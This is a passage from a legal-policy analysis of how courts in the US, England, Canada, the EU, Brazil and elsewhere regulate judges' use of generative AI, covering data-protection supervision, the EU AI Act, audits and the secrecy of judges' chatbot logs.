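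New York's approved list offers less assurance than it appears to. Under the courts' policy, approval by their technology division means that a product is safe "from a technological standpoint", not that it suits a particular task. Approval does not require any of the accuracy or bias tests that a court could run on closed cases. The October 2025 list included the free version of ChatGPT, but not the AI features of Westlaw or any other legal research platform. Yet the policy warns that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research and legal writing, and it discusses how to use specialised research products carefully. A judge who followed the list strictly could use ChatGPT but not those products. The list changes over time, so the court system can easily correct this.

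The policy also forbids users from uploading any filed document to an AI program outside the court system's control, even if the document is public, because a judge might later seal the case. A New York judge therefore may not use the free version of ChatGPT to summarise a brief, but may use the court's private Microsoft chatbot if they check the result.

England and Wales began with advice to judges, first issued in 2023. The October 2025 version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI but does not recommend using AI for legal research or legal analysis. Its most demanding instruction is that judges "must always read the underlying documents."

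Taken literally, that sentence addresses omissions better than California's duty to verify accuracy, because a judge who reads the whole file can notice that a summary has left out an argument. Reading the whole file also removes much of the reason for having a summary, though a judge may still find one useful for deciding what to read first. The guidance relies on judges to resist the temptation to read only the summary, which will be greatest in the longest cases, where a summary takes seconds and could save days of reading.

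The guidance also gives an executive agency a small role in judges' chambers. Judges should make sure that staff who use AI on a laptop from the Ministry of Justice or its courts agency have approval from one of the agency's managers. This is sensible for security, but a manager could affect how a judge's staff prepare cases by approving some uses and refusing others. If confidential information leaks, judges should contact a leadership judge and the Judicial Office, which supports the judiciary. The guidance has no similar procedure for false citations, so a judge who catches one isn't prompted to warn colleagues who use the same tool.

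A year later, the judges added firmer rules in their position statement of October 2026. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. A judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's assessment of the evidence, and a steering group under the lead judge for AI will examine legal, ethical, operational and security questions before a new product or use goes ahead. This review is broader than New York's, which covers only technical safety.

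The two English documents are not fully consistent. The older guidance explains how to switch off the chat history in ChatGPT and Google Gemini, while the newer statement bars both unless they are on the approved list. The guidance also discourages using AI for legal research. Yet according to an earlier article from Scottish Legal News, the Ministry of Justice announced a trial in June 2026 of AI assistants that would do legal research and analyse case material for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The guidance's objection to public chatbots may well not apply to a specialised tool. But the ministry's proposal makes the steering group's independence more important, because the state prosecutes most Crown Court cases.

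The US federal courts have the weakest national text of the three. Their interim guidance came out on 31 July 2025, eight days after Judges Wingate and Neals took down their faulty decisions. The Administrative Office describes it as general, non-technical suggestions. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions, and advises users to independently verify all AI output. It also encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which judges and staff may use locally approved tools.

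Many judges were slow to act on the guidance. In the survey of federal judges that December, many chambers still had no official AI policy and many judges had no training. The Administrative Office called the guidance temporary, but in June 2026 a federal judge in Texas told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own AI policy. A separate effort to write AI rules for federal litigation has also slowed, and officials are close to shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

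| Rule | Who made it | Does it bind judges when they decide cases? | Must tools have approval? | What must users verify? | Does it provide for compliance checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Rule 10.430 | Judicial Council | No, but it binds their staff through each court's policy | Each court decides | Accuracy, and biased or harmful content | No |
| California Standard 10.80 | Judicial Council | No, it is advice | No | The same, including material from others | No |
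| England and Wales, guidance and position statement | Senior judiciary | Partly: some wording is mandatory, but the guidance has no stated penalty | Yes | Every output used in judicial work | A steering group oversees tools, not individual judges' use |
| US federal interim guidance | Task force of judges and court staff | No | Each court decides | All AI output, as a recommendation | None that the Administrative Office mentions |
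| New York interim policy | Court administration | Yes | Yes | All AI content, for accuracy and bias | No |

### Newer rules in Canada, Australia and India

Canada's guidance for judges has moved from warnings towards practical instruction. Felsky and Eltis (2024) wrote the first national edition, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, for the Canadian Judicial Council and opened it with a preamble against delegating decisions. In *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*, Escott called it a significant step but wanted it to be more practical and comprehensive. In a 2026 survey, eleven courts said that the principles in the 2024 edition shaped how their judges approach generative AI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

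The council published a second edition on 20 October 2026. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the new edition encourages judges to use AI and includes an appendix with examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. For a judge who wants to know whether a chronology is acceptable but a draft is not, examples are more useful than a general duty of care. They also reduce the kind of uncertainty that California left by not defining adjudicative work, although any list will miss some uses.

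Under the Canadian guidelines, courts as institutions should also be ready to explain how they evaluated, approved and secured their AI systems, and what oversight keeps the use of those systems consistent with judicial independence. A court that had checked only a product's security, as New York's approval process does, could say little about its accuracy. A court can explain how it tested a system without revealing what a judge asked in a particular case.

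The guidelines are not binding, but the council that issued them also investigates complaints about federally appointed judges. A judge might reasonably expect the council to have the guidelines in mind when it considers a complaint about AI, which makes them harder to ignore.

Quebec's courts took a narrower approach in September 2026, with common guidelines for every level from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal. The guidelines allow judges to use AI for certain supporting tasks but not to replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). One stated aim was to address the lack of a secure, authorised tool in the courts' own systems (Carolino, *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI*, 2026).

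The lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects that Quebec's guidelines list prohibitions without explaining how judges can use AI properly, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). The objection has some merit, because judges with neither an approved tool nor practical instructions may experiment privately. But instructions written before the courts have chosen and tested a tool would have to be general. A court can give much better advice about checking summaries once it knows what its tool tends to leave out.

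The Supreme Court of Victoria issued judicial guidelines in May 2026, abandoning its earlier plan to deal with problems only as they arose in individual cases. The County Court issued its own practice note and guidelines the following month, according to *AI practice note, guidelines issued for Victorian County Court users, judicial officers* (Carolino, 2026). Case-by-case rulings would have worked poorly for judges' own AI use, because litigants seldom know about it and so cannot raise it.

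India may go further than any of these places. Its Supreme Court published draft regulations in June 2026 that would prohibit using AI to reach decisions, according to Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*. A prohibition in regulations would carry more weight than a caution in guidance. The regulations would still need to define when accepting a tool's draft becomes using the tool to decide, which the ethical ban on delegation leaves open.

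### Whether rules work without checks

Critics can fairly say that a rule telling judges to be careful relies on careless judges to follow it. A judge who looked up none of an order's 20 citations may sign the same text as one who looked up all of them, and nobody will notice the difference unless a citation is false and somebody tries to find it.

The federal cases support this criticism. Judge Neals's ban did not stop his intern from using ChatGPT, and Judge Wingate's corrected order cited a nonexistent case despite his chambers' review procedure. The cases show that a judge can have a sensible rule and still not know whether people are following it. They don't show that rules are useless, since nobody hears about the errors that a ban or review prevents.

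Guidance can also help honest judges who lack information. A judge who doesn't know that public chatbots may retain what users type will probably stop entering confidential facts after reading about the risk. The English guidance will work reasonably well for that purpose, even without an inspector. It will do less for a tired judge who knows the risk and trusts the tool anyway.

Defenders of voluntary guidance reply that compulsion by senior judges would be worse because it would threaten judges' independence in deciding cases. New York's policy shows that this concern is real. It lets any judge or court supervisor forbid people under their supervision to use an approved product for a particular task, but it does not specify whether a judge deciding a case counts as being under an administrative judge's supervision. If the judge does, an administrative judge could slow an unpopular judge's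 work by withdrawing a useful tool from that judge alone, without mentioning any case.

The argument from judicial independence is much weaker against duties that don't affect a judge's reasoning. Requiring every judge to take the same training course, or requiring chambers to confirm that each cited case exists before issuing an order, does not favour any litigant. Judges may interpret a precedent independently, but whether it exists is a question of fact. Courts could make these duties binding even in adjudicative work, along with the ban on putting confidential material into public systems. California uses "should" for all of them, which leaves judges more discretion than independence requires.

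Lists of approved AI tools keep confidential material out of insecure products, but they also let whoever controls the list decide which research tools judges have. A court can limit that power by giving all its judges the same list, publishing the reasons for each refusal and allowing judges to ask for another product. It should also let judges work without AI, so that they are never obliged to use an approved tool.

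Some compliance checks need no access to judges' drafts or searches. A court librarian could take a random sample of published decisions and look up every citation. As in the test of a tool, finding no invented cases in 300 decisions would suggest that fewer than about 1 per cent of decisions contain one. The librarian would send each error to the judge who made it for correction, and publish only the total. A determined reader could already find the same errors, and the check would apply equally to judges who never use AI. The court should still forbid its leaders to use the results in appraisals, because they could use a judge's error count as a pretext to punish unpopular decisions.

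The same method cannot show whether a judge read the documents behind a summary. A published decision may omit an argument because the tool dropped it, because the judge thought it too weak to mention, or because the judge carelessly overlooked it. Finding out which happened would require the tool's output and perhaps the judge's notes. England's rule that judges must always read the underlying documents is the best protection against omissions, but it is therefore also one of the hardest rules to enforce.

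## Outside regulators and the limit at judicial decisions

Legislation can put duties on the company that makes a court's AI tool and on the court that uses it, and can let an outside regulator enforce them. The regulator's power must not extend to the judge's decision. Two European Union laws limit that power in different ways: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of personal data, and the AI Act.

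### Who supervises personal data in a court

A judge who puts a case file into an AI tool almost always processes personal data, because the file names people and may describe their debts or illnesses. The GDPR applies to courts as it does to companies, but Article 55(3) bars national data protection authorities from supervising what courts do with data when "acting in their judicial capacity". An authority that could demand a judge's working papers, or penalise the court over them, could put pressure on the judge. Recital 20, in the law's explanatory preamble, suggests that bodies inside the judiciary could instead enforce the rules, remind judges of their obligations and handle complaints. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108+, contains a similar exclusion, as Juha explains in an article on data protection law in the courts.

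The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided how far "judicial capacity" extends in *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (C-245/20, 2022). At a hearing of the Dutch Council of State in October 2018, a journalist approached a litigant, Z, and Z's representative, X. X noticed that the journalist had case papers showing X's name and address and Z's national identification number. The Council's communication department had given reporters copies for the day. X and Z complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which replied that Article 55(3) left it no power to act.

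The CJEU held that the ordinary regulator could not supervise a court's decision to give case papers to a reporter. X and Z had a reasonable argument that it could, since sharing papers does not decide anything in a case. But recital 20 protects judicial tasks "including decision-making", which the CJEU took to imply that other tasks deserve protection too. The exception therefore covers all the processing that courts do in the course of their judicial activity, if outside supervision would be likely to influence judges' independence or weigh on their decisions, "whether directly or indirectly". This includes choosing what to tell journalists about a case. Whether the court had a legal basis for sharing the papers does not affect who may supervise it.

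The judgment does not free courts from supervision. Z had argued that the exception was invalid because it did not require countries to set up an alternative. The CJEU answered that the legislature had ruled out only an external supervisor. That helps little if a litigant's country has no internal supervisor, since recital 20 says only that such a body "should be possible".

In May 2018, the highest administrative courts in the Netherlands created a committee to advise them on data protection complaints. The regulator forwarded the complaints to this committee, which passed them to the president of the division that had shared the papers. The president consulted the committee and published a new policy on access to case files. The complaints therefore had some effect, but the president was assessing complaints about the president's own letter, and the committee could only advise. Its chair,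 Daalder, is also a member of the division. A committee with members from several courts, and a rule that nobody reviews their own court, would be more convincing.

The CJEU's reasoning almost certainly covers a judge's conversations with an AI tool. If supervising a press office's photocopies could influence judges, supervising the questions they ask while preparing a judgment could influence them far more. At the other extreme, the ordinary regulator can check staff payroll. The security of the server that runs a drafting tool is harder to classify. An inspector could test it without reading any queries, but a regulator that could shut the server down would have indirect influence over the court's work.

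The exception covers courts but not their suppliers. If a software company used judges' queries to train its own products, it would be processing the data for its own purposes, so the ordinary regulator could investigate. That power is valuable because the court may have no way to discover the practice.

Other countries may draw the line elsewhere. Albania, which is outside the EU, has a data protection law closely modelled on the GDPR. It said in its answers to the CCJE questionnaire that the national data protection commissioner will ultimately oversee data processing by public bodies, including courts that use AI. It mentioned no exception for judicial work, and without one the commissioner could ask to see what a judge had typed into an AI tool.

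### Which court tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, resembles product safety law. It puts most of its duties on the maker of a system, and those duties depend on the use the maker intends. Point 8(a) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. As CEPEJ notes, the Act allows these systems if they meet strict requirements.

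Recital 61 leaves out purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect how a court handles individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff. California draws a similar line between adjudicative and other tasks, and tools that rank urgent applications are hard to classify under either rule.

Article 6(3) provides a further way out. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

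- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals cannot use this exemption.

The exemption for preparatory tasks matters most to courts. The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples, but legal research also involves searching, and point 8(a) lists it as high-risk. The sensible distinction is whether the tool retrieves what the judge asks for or selects what the judge will see. An index of every exhibit in a file is preparatory, but a summary of the ten most important exhibits is not, because choosing them requires a judgment about the evidence.

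The exemption for improving finished work also needs care because, as the UN Special Rapporteur warned, polishing the language of a draft can change its legal meaning. A supplier that relies on any exemption must document its reasons before selling the product and show them to the authorities on request. A regulator can then challenge those reasons, but the supplier decides first whether an exemption applies, and has a commercial interest in choosing the lighter rules.

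### What makers and courts must do

The maker of a high-risk tool must manage its risks, check the quality of the data used to build it, write technical documentation and design the tool to record events automatically. It must state how accurate the tool is and give the court instructions for using it. It must design the tool so that a person can oversee it, remain aware of automation bias and disregard the output. For court tools, the maker certifies that it has met these requirements, and no outside laboratory has to confirm this.

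As the tool's user, the court must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Because it is a public body, it must also assess how the tool is likely to affect fundamental rights before first using it. If the tool helps to make decisions about people, the court must tell them it is being used.

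None of these duties has to change how a judge weighs a case. But if a court gives the oversight role to senior judges, they could use it as a pretext to supervise their colleagues' reasoning. It is safer for each judge to oversee the AI output in their own cases and for a technical team to watch for faults across the court.

These rules do not apply yet. The original date for the uses in Annex III was 2 August 2026, but amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027. Under the Act's transitional rules, if a supplier puts a tool into service before the new date and does not significantly change its design, the supplier and a public body using it have until August 2030 to comply. A court buying a drafting assistant now should therefore put the most important duties into the contract instead of relying on the Act.

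### One drafting tool under both laws

Suppose a company sells an EU court an assistant that reads the case file, finds precedents and drafts a judgment for the judge to edit. A draft that proposes an outcome is likely to influence the judge's decision, so the company would have a weak argument if it called the draft preparatory because the judge has the final say. Once the rules apply, the tool will be high-risk, and different people will be able to inspect different parts of it.

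| Part | Who may inspect it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its documentation and the data used to build and test it | The market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale | Access to source code requires a reasoned request and is a last resort |
| The company's use of court data for its own purposes | The data protection authority | It may not use the investigation to supervise the judges |
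| The court's log of judges' queries | A body inside the judiciary, if the country has one | Its powers depend on national law |
| The judgment | The appeal court | It reviews the result and the reasons, not the tool |

Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires each country to assign market surveillance of court tools to its data protection authority or to another authority with comparable guarantees of independence. It protects judges by providing that this surveillance must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with their activities when they act in their judicial capacity. A regulator that may not supervise a court's judicial data under the GDPR can therefore inspect the court's software under the AI Act.

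That arrangement makes sense if the authority examines the product and leaves the judges alone. The authority could rerun the company's tests, find that the assistant drops more defence arguments than prosecution arguments, and order the company to fix it. It would not need to know which judges had used the assistant.

The logs are the most likely source of conflict. The Act requires records that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which need not include every question a judge types. If the court's records do include these questions, Article 74(8) should prevent the authority from obtaining them. But the company has a separate duty to give the authority any automatic logs under the company's control, so the authority might try to get the questions from the company instead. Article 74(8) should prevent that too, but a court can make the dispute unlikely by keeping the questions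 on its own servers, where the company cannot read them.

The authority can also influence judges without seeing any logs, because it can have an unsafe product withdrawn. A withdrawal could deprive a whole judiciary of a research tool that happened to be good at finding arguments against the government, even though it would not favour a litigant in a particular case. Article 74(8) does not specify whether that would count as interference. The CJEU's broad reading of "judicial capacity" would support a court that objected, although the CJEU limited that reading to "the context of" the GDPR. The authority should at least publish the test results behind a withdrawal, so that judges can check whether the fault is real.

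A losing litigant has fewer rights than the regulator. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. A court could meet that request by naming the tool and describing its task. Explaining how far the judge relied on the tool's draft would reveal the judge's deliberations, and the Act does not expressly settle whether the litigant's interest in an explanation outweighs the confidentiality of those deliberations.

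### Judges who use a general chatbot

The drafting assistant is a convenient example because its maker built it for courts, but many users in courts have standard products instead. In October 2025, CEPEJ surveyed its network of European justice officials, and 46 per cent of the 33 respondents confirmed that courts used generative AI. Of those, 74 per cent mentioned standard products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or the translation tool DeepL, and 52 per cent mentioned customised ones (respondents could give both answers).

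Critics of the AI Act can fairly object that its high-risk rules do little about chatbots sold for general use. A company that excludes judicial work from its chatbot's terms has not made a court tool. It still has duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, such as documenting the model and summarising its training material, but it does not have to measure how often the chatbot misstates tenancy law. Better technical documentation would not have made the Spanish judge check the draft of a ruling that was issued with questions to ChatGPT still in it. Spain's judicial council addressed judges directly in a January 2026 instruction, which requires "real, conscious, and effective human control" according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*.

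The Act partly addresses this in Article 25, which transfers the maker's duties to anyone who gives a general product a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If a court officially adopted a chatbot for legal research, the court might legally become the maker of a high-risk system and need technical documentation that only the chatbot company could supply. The company would normally have to cooperate, but not if it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

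Italy may face this question. Its judicial council, the CSM, has agreed to let Copilot work on court documents provided that the problems the council identified are corrected, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice*. The Ministry of Justice ran the trial that the council relied on. The high-risk rules don't apply if judges use Copilot to tidy their emails, but if the ministry offers it to them for analysing evidence, the ministry could take on the maker's duties and have a reason to examine how judges use the product.

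Article 25 works poorly for a judge acting alone. A judge who pastes a brief into a private AI account may in theory have changed the product's purpose, but nobody would expect that judge to write a risk management plan. A market regulator that investigated would also have to examine the judge's work. The objection is therefore largely right about private use. Controlling such use requires rules for judges themselves, and only a body with legitimate authority over judges can enforce those rules without breaching judicial independence.

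### Brazil's judicial council as regulator

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) is such a body. It oversees the administration of nearly all the country's courts and can discipline judges. Nine of its fifteen members are judges, and the rest are two prosecutors, two lawyers and two citizens chosen by the houses of Congress. In March 2025 the council adopted Resolution 615, which replaced its 2020 AI rules and covers the tools and the people using them.

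The resolution bans some uses outright, including basing a judicial decision on a tool that predicts from someone's personality or behaviour whether they will commit a crime. It divides the rest into high-risk and low-risk. High-risk uses include assessing evidence and reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. Low-risk uses include transcribing hearings, anonymising documents and producing text to help judges draft, as long as the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version.

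The drafting assistant would thus be high-risk in the EU and could be low-risk in Brazil. The Brazilian rule depends on what the judge does, which makes sense for a council that governs judges. But it assumes effective supervision, which experiments have found to be unreliable. A judge who accepts a persuasive draft may sincerely believe that they supervised it, so the assistant could be classed as low-risk even when supervision has failed.

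Courts must register their AI systems on Sinapses, a national platform that the council runs. High-risk systems need regular audits and continuous monitoring, and a national committee keeps the risk categories under review. A shared register helps a court that finds a fault warn every other court using the same tool.

The resolution also covers general chatbots. Judges should preferably use tools that their court provides and monitors. If the court provides none, they may use commercial products under conditions that include user training and protection of confidential data. A judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit.

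This record would show how many decisions judges prepare with AI, which nobody can say for the US federal courts. It will miss some, because a court's system cannot detect a chatbot on a judge's own phone. The judges it misses may be the ones who use AI most carelessly.

The greater danger is that the same council makes the rules, can have the tools audited and disciplines the judges. In November 2023, before the resolution existed, it asked a federal judge to explain a decision containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. An inquiry into a published error is legitimate, but searching the automatic records for judges who use AI unusually often would be harder to justify, because the council could do it to judges whose decisions it disliked. The CNJ could reduce this risk by giving auditors only totals for each court and opening an individual record only after a specific complaint.

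### The Council of Europe's standards

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, advises courts without regulating them. Under its guidelines on generative AI, from CEPEJ, judges should not have to justify departing from an AI recommendation. Article 74(8) lacks this protection. Without it, disagreeing with the tool would take more work than following it, which could influence decisions even if nobody gave an order. CEPEJ also advises against designing models to be as persuasive as possible, and wants the state to pay for harm that AI errors cause.

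CEPEJ recommends that courts prefer customised tools to general chatbots and use commercial tools only under a formal contract. The contract should forbid the supplier from retraining its models on court data without permission, require it to delete the data after a set period, and state who is liable for a breach. A judge's private subscription includes none of these terms. A court can enforce them under its own contract now, while the EU's high-risk duties are still pending.

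The guidelines are less clear about who should control the system. One passage calls for the judiciary to have exclusive control of all technology and data. But the summary gives exclusive control to the public authority that provides the judiciary's IT services, and another passage would allow "governmental entities" to control the infrastructure. In many countries the justice ministry provides those services, so the ministry and a judicial council could each cite the guidelines to claim control of the servers. The guidelines also call for courts to use only interpretable models that reveal how they reach their results. Taken strictly, that would exclude today's large language models, whose inner workings researchers can explain only in part.

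Judges have since prepared their own text on AI in the judicial process. A working group of the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe's governments, finished a draft opinion in June 2026. The full CCJE was due to adopt it as Opinion No. 29 at a meeting on 23–25 November (CCJE, 2026). Five days after the meeting, *Ce se întâmplă dacă judecătorul îți soluționează dosarul cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* (Pușcaș, 2026) reported on new Council of Europe standards for judges' use of AI, which are probably that opinion.

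The standards treat using AI to draft judgments and their reasons as high-risk, which is closer to the EU's position than to Brazil's. Under them, only the judiciary should be able to authorise AI tools, judges should be free to refuse them, and litigants should be able to check how a court uses AI. Pușcaș also reports that the standards say judges who use unauthorised tools should be liable to discipline, which extends the standards to judges' use of private chatbots, an area the AI Act hardly covers.

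They do not bind any government, and some governments would have to change what they are doing to follow them. For example, if the judiciary alone could authorise tools, Albania's judges could refuse the prime minister's AI legal assistant even after the government had built it.

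## Records of AI use and who may see them

Litigants and auditors need records to check how a court uses AI, but some records reveal far more about a judge than others do. A published decision is open to everyone, while a log of a judge's questions to a chatbot may show arguments that the judge tried and dropped.

### Three levels of audit

In the least intrusive audit, a librarian checks the citations in a random sample of published decisions. This requires no log and nobody's cooperation, but it can't show where an error came from, because an invented case looks the same whether a clerk's chatbot or a party's lawyer supplied it.

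A more intrusive audit counts how many people across a court used a tool, how often and for what kind of task. If nobody opens the approved assistant while half the judges say in an anonymous survey that they use AI, many of them are probably using private accounts. But the counts don't show how carefully people used the tool.

The most intrusive form of audit is to read what a judge asked the tool and what it answered. Only this can show that a summary left out a line of defence, or that a judge asked the tool who should win. Even a complete log ends when the judge closes the program, so it can't show whether the judge then read the whole case file.

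| Audit | What the auditor sees | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking citations | Published decisions | Invented cases, false quotations, misstated precedents | Omissions, and whether anyone used AI |
| Counting use | Totals for the court | Growth in use, unused tools, training needs | Whether anyone checked the output |
| Reading questions and answers | The judge's work in progress | Omissions, leaked confidential facts, requests for an outcome | What the judge thought or read afterwards, and use on private devices |

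Combining the first two audits could show whether AI use goes with more errors, but small samples can mislead. Suppose an auditor checks 200 decisions, 50 of them prepared with AI, and finds false citations in three of those 50 and in one of the other 150. The rates are 6 per cent and 0.7 per cent, but even if AI made no difference, at least three of the four decisions with false citations would be among the 50 prepared with AI about 5 per cent of the time.

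### What 200 decisions can show

In a court of 40 judges who issue similar numbers of decisions, an auditor might check five decisions from each judge and find a false citation in four of the 200. The rate in the sample would be 2 per cent, but another 200 decisions might have given a different figure.

The usual formula for the margin of error works badly when errors are this rare. It gives a range of 0.1 to 3.9 per cent, with a lower limit implausibly close to zero. The Wilson interval, which statisticians prefer for small proportions, is

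(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the rate in the sample, n is the number of decisions and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.02 and n = 200, the interval runs from 0.8 to 5 per cent.

The court's leaders now know that the problem is neither negligible nor rampant, but this result is a poor basis for measuring progress. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent, the auditor would need to check about 2,300 decisions before the change and another 2,300 after it.

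The sample is weak evidence about any one judge because it includes only five decisions from each. Suppose the four errors came from four different judges. Each would have an error rate of 20 per cent in the sample, ten times the court's average. But if all 40 judges had the same true rate of 2 per cent, each would have a 9.6 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of at least one error in five decisions, so about four of them would have one by chance. By the Wilson formula, the true rate of a judge with one error in five could be anywhere from 4 to 62 per cent. A judge who put false citations in a fifth of all decisions would have no errors in the sample about a third of the time.

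The exception is when all four errors come from the same judge. Chance would then be a very poor explanation, because four errors scattered at random would all fall on one judge about once in 320,000 audits. The court should decide before the audit who would learn of such a result and what they could do with it, because if it waits, its leaders will make the rule with a particular colleague in mind.

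### How totals can identify a judge

Publishing totals instead of names can still reveal which judge made an error. Suppose two of the 40 judges hear all the tax cases, and the court publishes results by subject. If the tax row shows one false citation in ten decisions, each of the two judges will know whose it was. Anyone else could find out by checking the citations in those ten public decisions.

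Leaving out the tax row doesn't help if the court prints the overall total and every other row, because readers can find the missing figure by subtraction. The court would have to leave out a second row or merge tax with another subject. Readers can also subtract one month from the next. If 39 judges sent 3,900 queries in March and 40 sent 4,600 in April, people will attribute the extra 700 to the new judge, which could harm that judge even if it is wrong. If the report shows that every judge on the family list used AI, it identifies each of them as a user.

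Counts of how often judges use AI need more protection than citation errors, because outsiders can learn the counts only from the records. A court could publish the counts once a year, only for groups of at least ten judges, and combine the figures for its specialist judges with those from other courts.

### Why prompts resemble draft notes

*AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) offers judges sample prompts for drafting opinions. In one, the judge tells the tool that certain facts matter for a different reason than the draft gives. In another, the judge asks the tool to check whether the opinion has dealt with every error the appellant alleges and to list any it missed. A judge could have written either instruction in the margin of a clerk's draft. The prompts and the tool's answers together would show what the judge first overlooked and how the reasoning changed.

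A log of a judge's questions to an AI tool can expose more than margin notes do. It records the time of each question, an administrator can search logs from hundreds of cases at once, and the judge may be unable to delete any of it.

Deliberative secrecy should cover prompts and answers as well as drafts. The UN's principles forbid anyone to compel judges to testify about their deliberations, but that protection would do little if an official could read the same deliberations in a log. Protecting all the text and releasing only counts is safer than exempting harmless requests, such as one to correct commas, because somebody would have to read the log to separate them from the revealing ones.

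### Requests for officials' and litigants' logs

No published ruling appears to address whether an outsider can obtain a judge's chatbot log. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the federal courts, but state and foreign laws differ. If a justice ministry runs the servers that hold the log, someone might request it from the ministry under a law that would not cover the court.

The closest rulings concern other officials. In September 2025, Josh Wood asked the Louisville city government for all ChatGPT histories of the mayor's staff since January. The city refused, citing an exemption for notes and preliminary drafts. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld the refusal. Wood had argued that typing into ChatGPT was like talking to someone outside the government. The attorney general instead treated ChatGPT as a tool and compared the staff's inputs to notes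 that officials write on yellow pads and may keep or destroy as they like.

The answers were exempt for a different reason. City policy required a person to review everything ChatGPT produced, so no answer could be a final document. *"Preliminary" by Policy*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, finds the reasoning sound but notes that the attorney general limited it to this city's policy. The limit is important because staff may not follow a policy. The Mississippi order that named nonexistent plaintiffs was also supposed to be a preliminary draft, but it reached the public docket without review.

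An exemption doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Washington state has a similarly worded exemption, yet journalists obtained ChatGPT records from cities there, according to the California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog. Someone has since made a similar request in California.

Courts have also had to decide whether one litigant can see another's chatbot records. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a commercial case in New York, the plaintiff subpoenaed the prompts, outputs and account information of a defendant who had no lawyer, according to New England Biz Law Update (2026). The judge quashed the subpoena because the records were protected as legal research and preparation for the lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). A Texas judge privately read a party's ChatGPT conversations before ruling that sharing material with the chatbot had not necessarily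 waived this protection. Two federal courts had taken the same view and a third had disagreed, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

Judges can't rely on those rulings directly, because the protection belongs to people preparing for litigation. Deliberative secrecy gives judges a stronger claim. But a litigant seeking the prompts a judge typed into a public chatbot could argue that the judge had waived that secrecy, especially in England. Guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary there tells judges to regard anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". That is sound security advice, but the litigant could quote it to support the waiver argument.

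### Suppliers and deletion

A request for records can also go to the supplier. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to newspapers suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI had wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that a district judge upheld the order for all 20 million logs in January 2026.

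A judge with an ordinary account could have been one of the users in the sample, who had no part in the dispute, though nobody has shown that it contains a judge's conversations. Removing the account name might not hide the judge, because a question that sets out the facts of a case identifies the case, and the public record shows who decided it. A protective order limits what the newspapers may do with the logs but doesn't restore the judge's control over them.

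Deleting records is the surest protection against later requests to see them, but it also destroys evidence of errors. According to the English guidance, conversations in ChatGPT and Google Gemini disappear permanently after 30 days if the user has switched off chat history. Records deleted on that schedule would have been gone by the time the false citations in the Georgia murder case came to light, six months after the judge signed the order.

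A court can keep counts of AI use for years and delete the text of conversations much sooner. Six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act for automatic logs, would be a reasonable starting point, with an exception that lets the judge preserve the log of a case under challenge. Some errors will surface after the text is deleted, but anyone can still check the citations in the published decision without the log.

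### The 2001 dispute over court computers

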